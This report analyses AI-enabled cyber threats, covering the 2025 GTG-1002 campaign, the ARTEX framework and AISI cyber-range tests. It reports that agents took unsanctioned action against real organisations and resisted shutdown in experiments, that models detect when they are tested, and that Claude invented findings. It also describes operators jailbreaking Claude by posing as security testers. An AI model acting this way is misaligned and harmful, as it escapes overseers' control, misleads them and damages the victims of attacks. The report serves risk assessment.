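# AI-enabled threats to critical systems: hacking, terrorism and loss of control over internet-connected AI agents

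## The three threats and how analysts judge them

Artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger the systems a society depends on in at least three ways. Hackers could use it to break into computers. Violent extremists could use it to plan attacks. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, could do damage that nobody asked for. The third case may involve no malicious person, which changes both what analysts look for and what they can accept as proof.

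Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger a society, such as power, water, hospitals, finance and telecommunications. US law uses a similar test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, a 2001 statute covers systems whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, the official list from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has 16 sectors, including energy, water and healthcare but also commercial facilities. The list is much broader than the test, so an attack can hit a listed sector without endangering a society, as when a thief locks the billing computer of one clinic.

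To cause physical damage, a hacker usually also needs access to an industrial control system, the set of computers that run physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and substations. For example, a hacker who can read a power company's email would still need access to the control system, and some knowledge of the equipment it runs, to switch off a substation.

### Hackers, extremists and agents

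AI can help a hacker at most stages of an attack, from choosing a target to stealing the data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey guided by over 100 experts, found AI strongest at writing malicious code and at spotting vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let an attacker in. In the final of one US competition, an AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. Underground markets already sell ready-made AI attack tools. Up to early 2026, though, AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or more numerous, and had not created new ones.

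Extremists have less use for code, and *Converging Risks* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, lists their likely uses of AI as propaganda, recruitment, choosing targets and surveillance. It treats a threat as intent multiplied by capability, and a chatbot that answers questions mainly increases capability. That increase is limited because a physical attack needs materials and practice as well as information. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts make the same argument about biological weapons, since they think getting the equipment and carrying out the procedures are still serious obstacles for novices.

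An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. Because an agent acts directly, people have fewer chances to step in than with a plain chatbot, whose output a person reads before anything happens in the world.

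How much harm a bad step can do depends heavily on how the agent is set up. If it has internet access, its mistakes can reach other people's machines, and a web page it reads may contain hidden instructions that hijack it (security researchers call this prompt injection). An agent that holds its user's stored passwords can do whatever those passwords allow, and its logins look like the user's own. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make a serious mistake. If, for illustration, one step in a thousand goes badly wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such step is about 1% in a ten-step task and about 63% in a thousand-step task.

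An unsanctioned action is one that an AI agent takes without its operators' authorisation. It can be trivial, and switching the agent off may be enough to resolve it. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, either temporarily or permanently. Bengio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such a case would require an AI system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three conditions. Some consider such a loss of control implausible, while others think it could result in human extinction.

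The argument about models' tendencies has so far relied on controlled laboratory experiments, in which models with broad goals have resisted shutdown or manipulated the conditions of their own tests. The Federation of American Scientists notes that critics call the settings artificial and say some of the prompts invited the behaviour. Both sides can now debate real events too. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

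Developers use refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account bans as safeguards against harmful use. These work best while the model runs on the developer's own computers. A model's weights are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its users can remove the refusals, and they have no account for the developer to ban. Weights also matter for self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. If the agent copies its own model, it needs both the weights and a machine powerful enough to run them.

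### Threat models, uplift and expected harm

To turn a list of AI capabilities into a risk estimate, analysts usually build a threat model, which traces the steps from an actor and a motive, through capabilities, to a harm, so that others can check each step. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides this chain into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a capable model, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death. The model's capability is only a hazard, not a harm in itself, because the same model could be used for medical research.

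Writing the chain down lets a sceptic dispute a single link. For example, the model may write working code, but the attacker may still have no way into the industrial control system. Chin prefers the term "risk modelling" because "threat" implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none. That objection is fair for agents, but the chain still applies if the agent or a malfunction takes the attacker's place.

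Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the best means available without it. A chatbot that repeats a public manual gives no uplift to someone who would have found the manual anyway, but it may give a lot to someone who would have given up looking.

This is where talk of AI "lowering barriers" gets confusing, because the phrase has two meanings. It can mean that more people become able to attack at all. It can also mean that people who were already able do more damage. Bengio and colleagues describe the question of which effect dominates as an open debate in the case of biological weapons. A simple product keeps the two apart:

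expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

In a hypothetical example, 100 attempts that each have a 1% chance of success produce one success on average. If AI raises this to 200 attempts with a 1.5% chance each, the average rises to three. These two modest increases triple the expected harm, even though the damage per success stays the same.

Newcomers are probably worse at this than veterans, however. If the 100 extra attempts came from beginners with a 0.2% chance each, while the veterans stayed at 1%, the total would be 1.2 successes. Or suppose that no newcomers arrive, the veterans still succeed once, and AI lets them do three times the damage. The expected harm is then the same as with three ordinary successes, and measures against beginners would do nothing about it. (These numbers are invented as well.)

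An average is also a poor forecast for any one year. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them at 1% produce no successes about 37% of the time, and 200 at 1.5% produce none about 5% of the time. A year without a success is therefore some evidence for the lower estimate, but it would take several such years to be convincing. The damage term can also leave out a great deal. NotPetya, malicious software that spread automatically between connected systems, caused disruption far beyond its original target.

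US security agencies commonly use a similar formula: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. The Federation of American Scientists adopts it as a heuristic but warns against reading it as a literal equation. Attackers adapt to defences, so the factors change.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Nobody has good measurements of all the factors, so analysts assess them using evidence that varies widely in strength. A reasonable ranking of the evidence on whether AI adds to the harm is, from strongest to weakest, controlled trials, simulated networks, recorded incidents, tests without a comparison group, expert judgement and crisis exercises. Recorded incidents are the strongest evidence, however, on whether something can happen at all.

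A controlled trial gives the same task to people with AI and to people without it, ideally assigned at random, and the difference between the groups is the uplift. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks and have to argue that these resemble the real one. Results also become outdated quickly. On biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues found that earlier trials showed little or no effect, often with few and possibly unrepresentative participants. A later trial, in which the models ran without the relevant safeguards, showed substantial help compared with internet access alone. These findings need not conflict, since the models improved in between, but an old trial that found no effect offers little reassurance about a new model.

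A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people can test attack skills safely. Ranges are useful because a model has to carry out the steps of an attack in sequence, and testers can compare different models under the same conditions. A success shows that the model can complete the attack under those conditions, but real networks may have defenders who respond, and the model may know less about them. For instance, tests in which a model can read the target's source code do not reliably predict what it can do without that code.

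The safety of such tests depends on the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent away from outside systems. Some tests deliberately give agents internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, does this to learn what people could do if they misused the models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents in a routine cyber evaluation that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

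Recorded incidents, such as the 2025 espionage campaign, had real victims, so their realism is not in question. But nobody knows how the same attackers would have done without AI, or how many others tried and failed. Trends have the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues cite a count in which ransomware attacks (which lock files until the victim pays) on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year, but they judge that AI's contribution to the wider growth in data theft and ransomware was limited and probably secondary to other causes. Better detection can also raise such counts, and attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines leave no record with any developer.

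This is much less of a problem for agents. If an agent breaks into a company without anyone's orders, analysts don't need to estimate whether a human attacker would have succeeded without AI. One well-documented case proves that this can happen, but it gives little evidence of how often it does.

Many published results come from tests that score a model's answers to questions or puzzles without a comparison group. If a chatbot provides an attack plan, its safeguards have failed, but the test doesn't show whether the plan would work or whether it is better than what a search engine would have turned up. Scores can also overstate or understate a model's abilities. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking contest but then solved nothing in a professional one. Outsiders have reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found, just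 by adding better software around them. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

Analysts rely on expert judgement for the links that no experiment can test, but an expert's estimate of 5% only states what that expert believes. The Federation of American Scientists traces much of the disagreement among experts to the comparisons they start from. Those who see AI as a bubble think of cryptocurrency, those who see a normal technology think of electricity, and those who expect autonomous systems think of pandemics or biological evolution. These groups can draw quite different conclusions from the same test score. When experts agree, it may be partly because they share a starting comparison.

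In a crisis exercise, participants play officials or executives who must respond to an invented emergency. This is a good way to discover problems such as two agencies each expecting the other to act, or nobody having the authority to disconnect a network. It gives no evidence about how likely the emergency is, because the organisers decided that it would happen.

### Who makes the assessments

Think tanks write many of the threat models and run many of the exercises. They depend on funders, some of whom have strong views. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, funded the work of the Federation of American Scientists. The federation's report cites one of the institute's statements among the sources for the most alarmed position it describes. The report discloses the funding and says its views are its authors' own.

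Government institutes such as AISI can test models before public release, which few others can do. But they need developers to keep cooperating, and they work for governments that may want the AI industry to grow. Government auditors are more independent of the companies, but their job is to find shortcomings, which gives them an incentive to report striking failures rather than careful measurements of uplift.

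AI developers have the best evidence because they hold the records of what users and agents did. The Federation of American Scientists points out that firms may prioritize performance, market share or speed of release. The resulting bias can go either way. A company may play down a danger to avoid regulation, or publish a dramatic case of misuse to show how vigilant it is and how capable its model has become. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk on every source that comes from an AI company or mostly from its staff. They cite five sources for developers' reports that attackers are using their models, and all five have an asterisk. Outsiders can seldom check those reports against the underlying records.

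## The 2025 espionage campaign run largely by an AI agent

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, noticed that someone was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Over the next ten days, it investigated the extent of the operation and banned the accounts behind it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic published no evidence for that attribution. China's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Independent's *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China*.

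The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins, some at major technology companies and government agencies, but named no victims. If a handful means about five, the hackers breached about one in six of their targets. CISA counts the financial and chemical sectors as critical infrastructure, but the hackers wanted information, and Anthropic reports no damage to equipment or interruption of services.

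### How people and the model divided the work

The operators built a framework around Claude Code. Claude split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to other copies of itself. The copies ran standard security tools and returned the results, while the framework tracked each attack's progress. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the operators posed as employees of security firms who were testing their clients' defences. Each task also looked legitimate when Claude saw it in isolation.

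The campaign had six phases, with people most involved at the start and at a few points of approval:

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Very little | Chose the targets and deceived the model about the purpose |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' networks at once and listed possible weak points | Gave general directions |
| Finding a way in | Looked for vulnerabilities, wrote attack code and tested it | Approved the move to an actual break-in |
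| Spreading through the network | Collected login details and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the logins and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved the final selection |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | Apparently handed the access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the "tactical" work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. In one of its two worked examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and using it to get in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If the low ends of these ranges go together and the high ends go together, people contributed about 3–5% of the working time in these examples,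 well below the 10–20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to them. The total presumably includes choosing targets and other work outside the examples, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it weighted different kinds of work.

A high share of automated work is also less remarkable than it sounds, because a conventional network scanner does almost all of the scanning once someone starts it. The claim that Claude used the results of one step to choose the next is more interesting, since a conventional scanner does this only in ways its programmers set in advance. People still decided whom to attack, when to break in and what to steal.

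Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. Some of the passwords it reported did not work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. The operators therefore had to spend time checking every result, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Several security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as the addresses of an attacker's servers) that let other defenders look for the same intruder. The omission is serious because outsiders need these traces to confirm the campaign or find victims that Anthropic missed. The company says that it informed the authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate,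 so some outsiders may have seen more, but readers still can't check the public version.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get a model to work so obediently when other users get refusals and nonsense. Anthropic said the agent invented some results, which partly supports his doubt. But an agent doesn't have to be very reliable to succeed against a handful of 30 targets when people check its output.

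Other critics compared the campaign with hackers' existing use of Metasploit, a toolkit that has automated parts of an attack for about two decades. Anthropic's own findings lend this comparison some support. The operators relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and most of their custom software connected those tools to Claude. Anthropic, however, concludes from the same facts that a sophisticated attack no longer needs sophisticated tools. Choosing between these readings would require knowing how many people the group would have needed, and for how long, with the same tools but without Claude. Nobody outside the group knows that, so how much Claude helped remains unmeasured.

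The company also has an interest in the story. Its report ends by recommending AI for cyber defence and mentions that the company's investigators used Claude extensively. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the people behind such warnings of trying to scare politicians into regulating open-source models out of existence. Such a motive is a good reason to want the evidence, but it doesn't show that the account is false. The report also includes details that a pure advertisement would have left out, such as the failure of Claude's safeguards and the findings Claude fabricated. The company's announcement first put the pace of the attack at thousands of requests per second, but the company soon corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected pace is far less dramatic, since ordinary scanning software can easily match it.

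The campaign's existence seems well enough established, but the 80–90% figure rests on one company's unpublished records. It is harder to say how common such campaigns were in 2025. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught this one only because it took place on a platform that the company's own staff monitor for abuse.

### What attackers have done since

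Other companies have since described similar activity, which makes it less likely that GTG-1002 was a one-off or an invention. On 4 June 2026 two industry witnesses testified before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the US House Committee on Homeland Security. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026), the head of Google's threat intelligence group said that Google had recently seen a suspected China-linked group use agents against Asian technology firms. One agent had a memory system and could map a target and switch between tools based on its own results. The group also used several agents together to find and confirm vulnerabilities. Joyce described this as a move towards autonomous reconnaissance but did not say whether the group got into any of the firms.

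She gave two further examples. A North Korean group had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse attack code, building up a collection that would have been impractical to manage by hand. A criminal group had used AI to find and exploit a zero-day, a vulnerability the software's maker does not know about. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google and the maker fixed the flaw first. This was the only zero-day attack Google had been able to trace to AI, although Joyce expected that others were already in use.

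The second witness, Chris Meserole, directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include Anthropic and Google. He told the subcommittee that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced agents from reconnaissance to data theft. His written testimony cites Google and Anthropic for this, so it adds little independent confirmation.

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a much less capable attacker, a Russian-speaking hacker or group, got into more than 600 firewalls (the devices that control traffic into a network) in 55 countries. The owners had left login pages open to the internet and protected them with weak passwords, and AI helped the attacker find and use these mistakes in bulk. Researchers at Amazon concluded that the attacker had exploited no software flaw, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The attacker then moved into victims' internal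 networks and tried to reach their backups, as criminals typically do before they deploy ransomware.

### The FBI's alert on ARTEX

By the autumn, attackers no longer had to build their own framework. In July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX divides the job among AI agents that operate existing security tools. It relies on outside models and can connect to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and others.

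In an alert published on 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the FBI stated that various malicious groups had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations around the world. The sectors it named are financial services, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. Several of these are critical infrastructure, but the bureau's summary does not describe any loss of power, water or medical care.

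The FBI also states that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Privileged access is administrator-level control, which lets an intruder create accounts, change settings and read most of what a system holds. The figure seems to come from Microsoft. The FBI's alert cites the same source for it as for an attack on customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other firms' computers. Three weeks before the alert, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) had attributed that attack to a group it calls Storm-0940. So the two publications probably count as one piece of evidence.

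Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that Microsoft considers Storm-0940 to be aligned with the Chinese government. Microsoft observed the fast intrusions "in multiple instances" but found that most of the group's targeting failed. Three hours is therefore how long the group's quickest successes took. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the same group without AI.

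Details of the ConnectWise case suggest that the agents contributed less than the headlines implied. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* describes two lines of attack. In the first, automated password guessing produced more than 151,000 failed logins at eight organisations and no successful ones. The second used credentials stolen from ConnectWise applications, which its customers' systems already trusted. This worked, but it was unclear how the group had obtained the credentials. The security firm Huntress noticed that the intruder went through the customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and thought this looked like a script working from a list, which would not require AI.

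Accounts of the damage also differ. The FBI originally wrote that the theft "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments. A reprint six days later, Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), has "attempted sign-ins" instead, which matches Microsoft's account. Huntress's counts of successful sign-ins are several times smaller than 2,250. It had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 customers by 16 October, and a day later it counted more than 300 successes among almost 1,000 customers with suspicious activity.

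Criminals as well as spies have used ARTEX. The FBI links it to thefts from South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal details of about 67,000 people. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* describes two further cases. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX. The gang stole about 8.2 million records in these attacks. The security firm CrowdStrike found that a Chinese espionage group, Vapor Panda, had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine, a success rate of around 4% if CrowdStrike found all the successes. A group whose agents do most of the work can tolerate such a low rate because each further attempt takes little extra effort.

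Anthropic could ban GTG-1002's accounts, but ARTEX is much harder to withdraw. Its developer denied responsibility for the crimes and took down the original on 8 October, but copies and a paid version still circulate. The FBI found that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, because these were capable and cheap and showed no visible guardrails when the user presented the task as a penetration test. DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, so attackers can avoid account bans altogether.

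Nobody knows how many people use ARTEX for crime. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam) reports that the security firm Check Point found 1,608 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) attributes a similar count to another firm, Censys. Some of these panels may belong to legitimate testers, and the counts exclude any behind a firewall.

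### Mostly familiar attacks, carried out faster

Almost all the attacks in this record are of a familiar kind. Long before language models, spies stole data from governments and technology companies, criminals guessed weak passwords, and attackers used a supplier to reach its customers. The ARTEX cases continue the pattern that Bengio and colleagues had found up to early 2026.

*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that agents accelerate existing threats and also change their structure in three ways: attackers can delegate decisions to software, one person can run hundreds or thousands of agents at once, and AI systems themselves become targets. Attackers can target these systems through prompt injection or through jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety restrictions. The GTG-1002 campaign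 showed the first two changes, though at a more modest scale and with people still making the main decisions. It also showed the third, since the operators jailbroke Claude by lying about who they were. But Claude was the tool they were using, and Anthropic's report does not describe them hijacking a victim's AI system, which would have been a bigger departure from older attacks.

A few other cases are better candidates for something new. Meserole mentions malware, discovered in late 2025, that uses a general-purpose model to write harmful functions while the malware is running. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a Russian state group that used a related type of program against Ukrainian targets. Greig reports that Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal login keys for AI services, then using those keys to run the next round of theft. Criminals have long reinvested what they steal, but here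 the stolen keys directly power the tool that does the stealing. So far, such cases make up a small part of the record.

Greater speed can matter a lot even if every step is familiar. Suppose a security team needs eight hours to investigate an alarm and shut an intruder out. The team can still stop an attack that has been cut from three weeks to three days, but not one cut from ten hours to three. The FBI makes a similar point about ARTEX, whose noisy traffic may set off alarms but which can finish before defenders have coordinated a response. Joyce also warned that industry standards are based on how quickly people can respond, which is too slow for attacks this fast. Speed seems to be the most convincing reason to think that agents change the nature of the threat, though its effect depends as much on the defender as on the attacker. An organisation that can automatically cut off a suspicious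 account loses much less from a three-hour attack.

### Who has gained more

Anthropic concluded from the GTG-1002 campaign that less experienced groups could now potentially mount large attacks of the same kind. The campaign is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic describes the group behind it as well resourced and professionally coordinated. Csernatoni and Pawlak think the episode shows AI multiplying the reach of a few skilled people rather than a "full democratization" of hacking, although they expect the barriers for criminals and ideological groups to fall over time.

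The firewall campaign is the best evidence that AI has helped novices, but it also shows that this help was not enough to get past competent basic security. The attacker used AI to break into hundreds of badly protected devices but, according to The Hacker News (2026), failed repeatedly at anything beyond the most straightforward routes. The attacker's notes recorded targets that had installed their software updates, closed the relevant connections or offered no way in that the tools could use.

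The FBI goes further, stating that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. That may well be true, but the ConnectWise attack, which Microsoft and others have described most fully, involved a state-aligned group that had been active since 2021. The alert's summary includes no example of a beginner using ARTEX against a well-defended organisation. The South Korean gang might be one, but public accounts include little about how skilled its members were.

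An attacker's skill is also becoming harder to judge from the outside. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis of a year of misuse cases at Anthropic, questions the usual assumption that a hacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques indicates how dangerous they are. An agent can supply a wide range of techniques to someone who understands very little about them. Clumsy attackers are also easier to study. AWS learned so much about the firewall campaign because the attacker had failed to secure the operation's own systems. Skilled groups leave less evidence, so the public record probably understates what they do with AI.

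Opinion is divided on whether AI helps skilled or novice attackers more. *Weaponising AI* (2026), an essay in the international security journal *Survival*, argues that AI has made experienced hackers more effective and given newcomers sophisticated methods. Meserole called it an open question which attackers will gain most. Evidence up to November 2026 suggests that newcomers can now reach many more weak targets, while skilled groups can run more operations against strong ones with the same number of people. For espionage against governments and large companies, the gain to skilled groups looks more important, because state-linked groups are behind most of the confirmed break-ins at such targets.

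The balance may be different for critical infrastructure, because many of its operators are weak targets. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect utilities, hospitals and municipalities to be among the most exposed, since they often have few technical staff and little spare capacity. Meserole told the subcommittee that a skilled hacker may never have found a small water company worth the effort, but that this protection disappears once an agent can do most of the work.

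## The simulated network attack that AI models learned to finish

In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved each break-in, so the case could not show whether a model can carry out a whole attack alone. AISI, the UK government's testing institute, tests this on its cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines across four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

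The test starts after the break-in, when the model already has access to part of the network. The model continues until it has full control or has used up its budget of 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. AISI scores each attempt by the number of steps completed, so a model that gets stuck halfway still gets a partial score.

Long chains of steps are difficult even for a model that is good at the individual steps, and a small gain in reliability can double the number of attacks it completes. Suppose, as a simplification, that every step has the same chance of success and that one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at 96.3% of steps would then finish all 32 about 30% of the time, and one that succeeds at 98.4% would finish about 60% of the time.

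AI models improved quickly at the simulated attack in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, completed 16 steps on average. In April, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish the attack, in three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* raised GPT-5.5's figure to three in ten and reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten.

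With only ten attempts, a gap of three or more would appear about a quarter of the time even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. Better evidence that the newer version had improved comes from "Cooling Tower", AISI's range with a simulated industrial control system. No model had completed it before, and the newer version did so in three of ten attempts.

Cooling Tower is the closest of these tests to an attack on critical infrastructure. The earlier Mythos Preview got stuck among the range's ordinary office computers, so its failure provided little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The later success shows that a model can complete an undefended simulation, but causing a large blackout would require much more than control of one simulated system.

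### Measuring the length of tasks

AISI also tracks the length of cyber task that a model can complete with 80% reliability. It uses a collection of self-contained puzzles, each of which tests a narrow skill such as analysing a program without its source code. The length of a puzzle is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the puzzles and used experts' estimates for the rest. From a model's successes and failures, it then estimates how long a puzzle can be before the success rate drops below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the answer was 16 minutes. (This is a measure of difficulty in human time, and the model itself may need more or less than 16 minutes.)

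In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The length grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. Leaving out any single model moves the faster estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend, partly because the puzzles had become too easy. Only six puzzles take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI had few human timings for any of them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so this test can't measure its limit.

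The puzzles also have a limit of only 2.5 million tokens, which keeps old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do. A separate project, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens for the tasks it had failed, and the length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The project estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks, using data from METR, a research non-profit. The three estimates roughly agree despite using different tasks and thresholds, which gives some reason to trust them.

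People disagree about whether this progress should have been a surprise. Meserole testified at a June hearing that the latest models were not a sudden jump and were in line with forecasts from over a year earlier, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). That may be true of some forecasts, but the new models overtook AISI's within months.

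### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI's forecasts soon proved wrong again. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, describes a range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers of the earlier ranges had arranged weaknesses into a route for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design without finding a complete way through, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

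The models had to obtain the stored, scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research part of the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

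AISI spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI was also struck that the models tested hypotheses with experiments, combined what they had learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges.

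Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with any true success rate above about 78%. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, and a single unusual weak spot in it could explain every success. The runs show that the model is reliable on that network, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would do on a different one.

### What the ranges leave out

The two company networks differ in several ways that affect how far their results carry over to real ones:

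| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Way through | Designers placed the weaknesses in a chain | No planted route |
| Starting point | Inside the network | Inside the network through a setup error, without passwords |
| Defensive software | None | Automated protection on the machines |
| People or AI responding to alarms | None | None |
| Complete attacks by the best model | 6 of 10 (May 2026) | 12 of 12 (December 2026) |

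The Last Ones also does not penalize or stop a model for conspicuous actions, such as trying hundreds of passwords or scanning every machine. A human intruder who did this in a well-monitored company would risk being locked out within minutes. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

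Zero Energy partly addresses that doubt. Its security is much better, but AISI had to turn off one Windows protection for stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates released since September. The setup error, in a router, let the models skip work they should have had to do to reach internal servers. AISI ran the range without internet access, unlike a July evaluation that had it. OpenAI later disclosed that agents in the July evaluation went beyond the scope of the test.

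Other differences make the range harder to attack than a real network. Zero Energy has no staff to trick and none of the forgotten old machines that build up in a real company. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded to the result in the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

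AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This fairly describes the models' technical skill, since better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the results. It is less convincing as a guide to what would happen in a real attack, because nobody was trying to stop the models in the test.

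The test's most important gap seems to be the lack of a human response. A security team that needs eight hours to shut an intruder out could have stopped a typical 15-hour run if it noticed the intruder within the first seven hours. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests for similar reasons. AISI announced in April that it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time response. Until it publishes results from them, it will remain unclear whether a model can finish before anyone reacts.

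### The Critical rating and restricted release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. In September it formally rated the model as Critical, the first of its models at that level.

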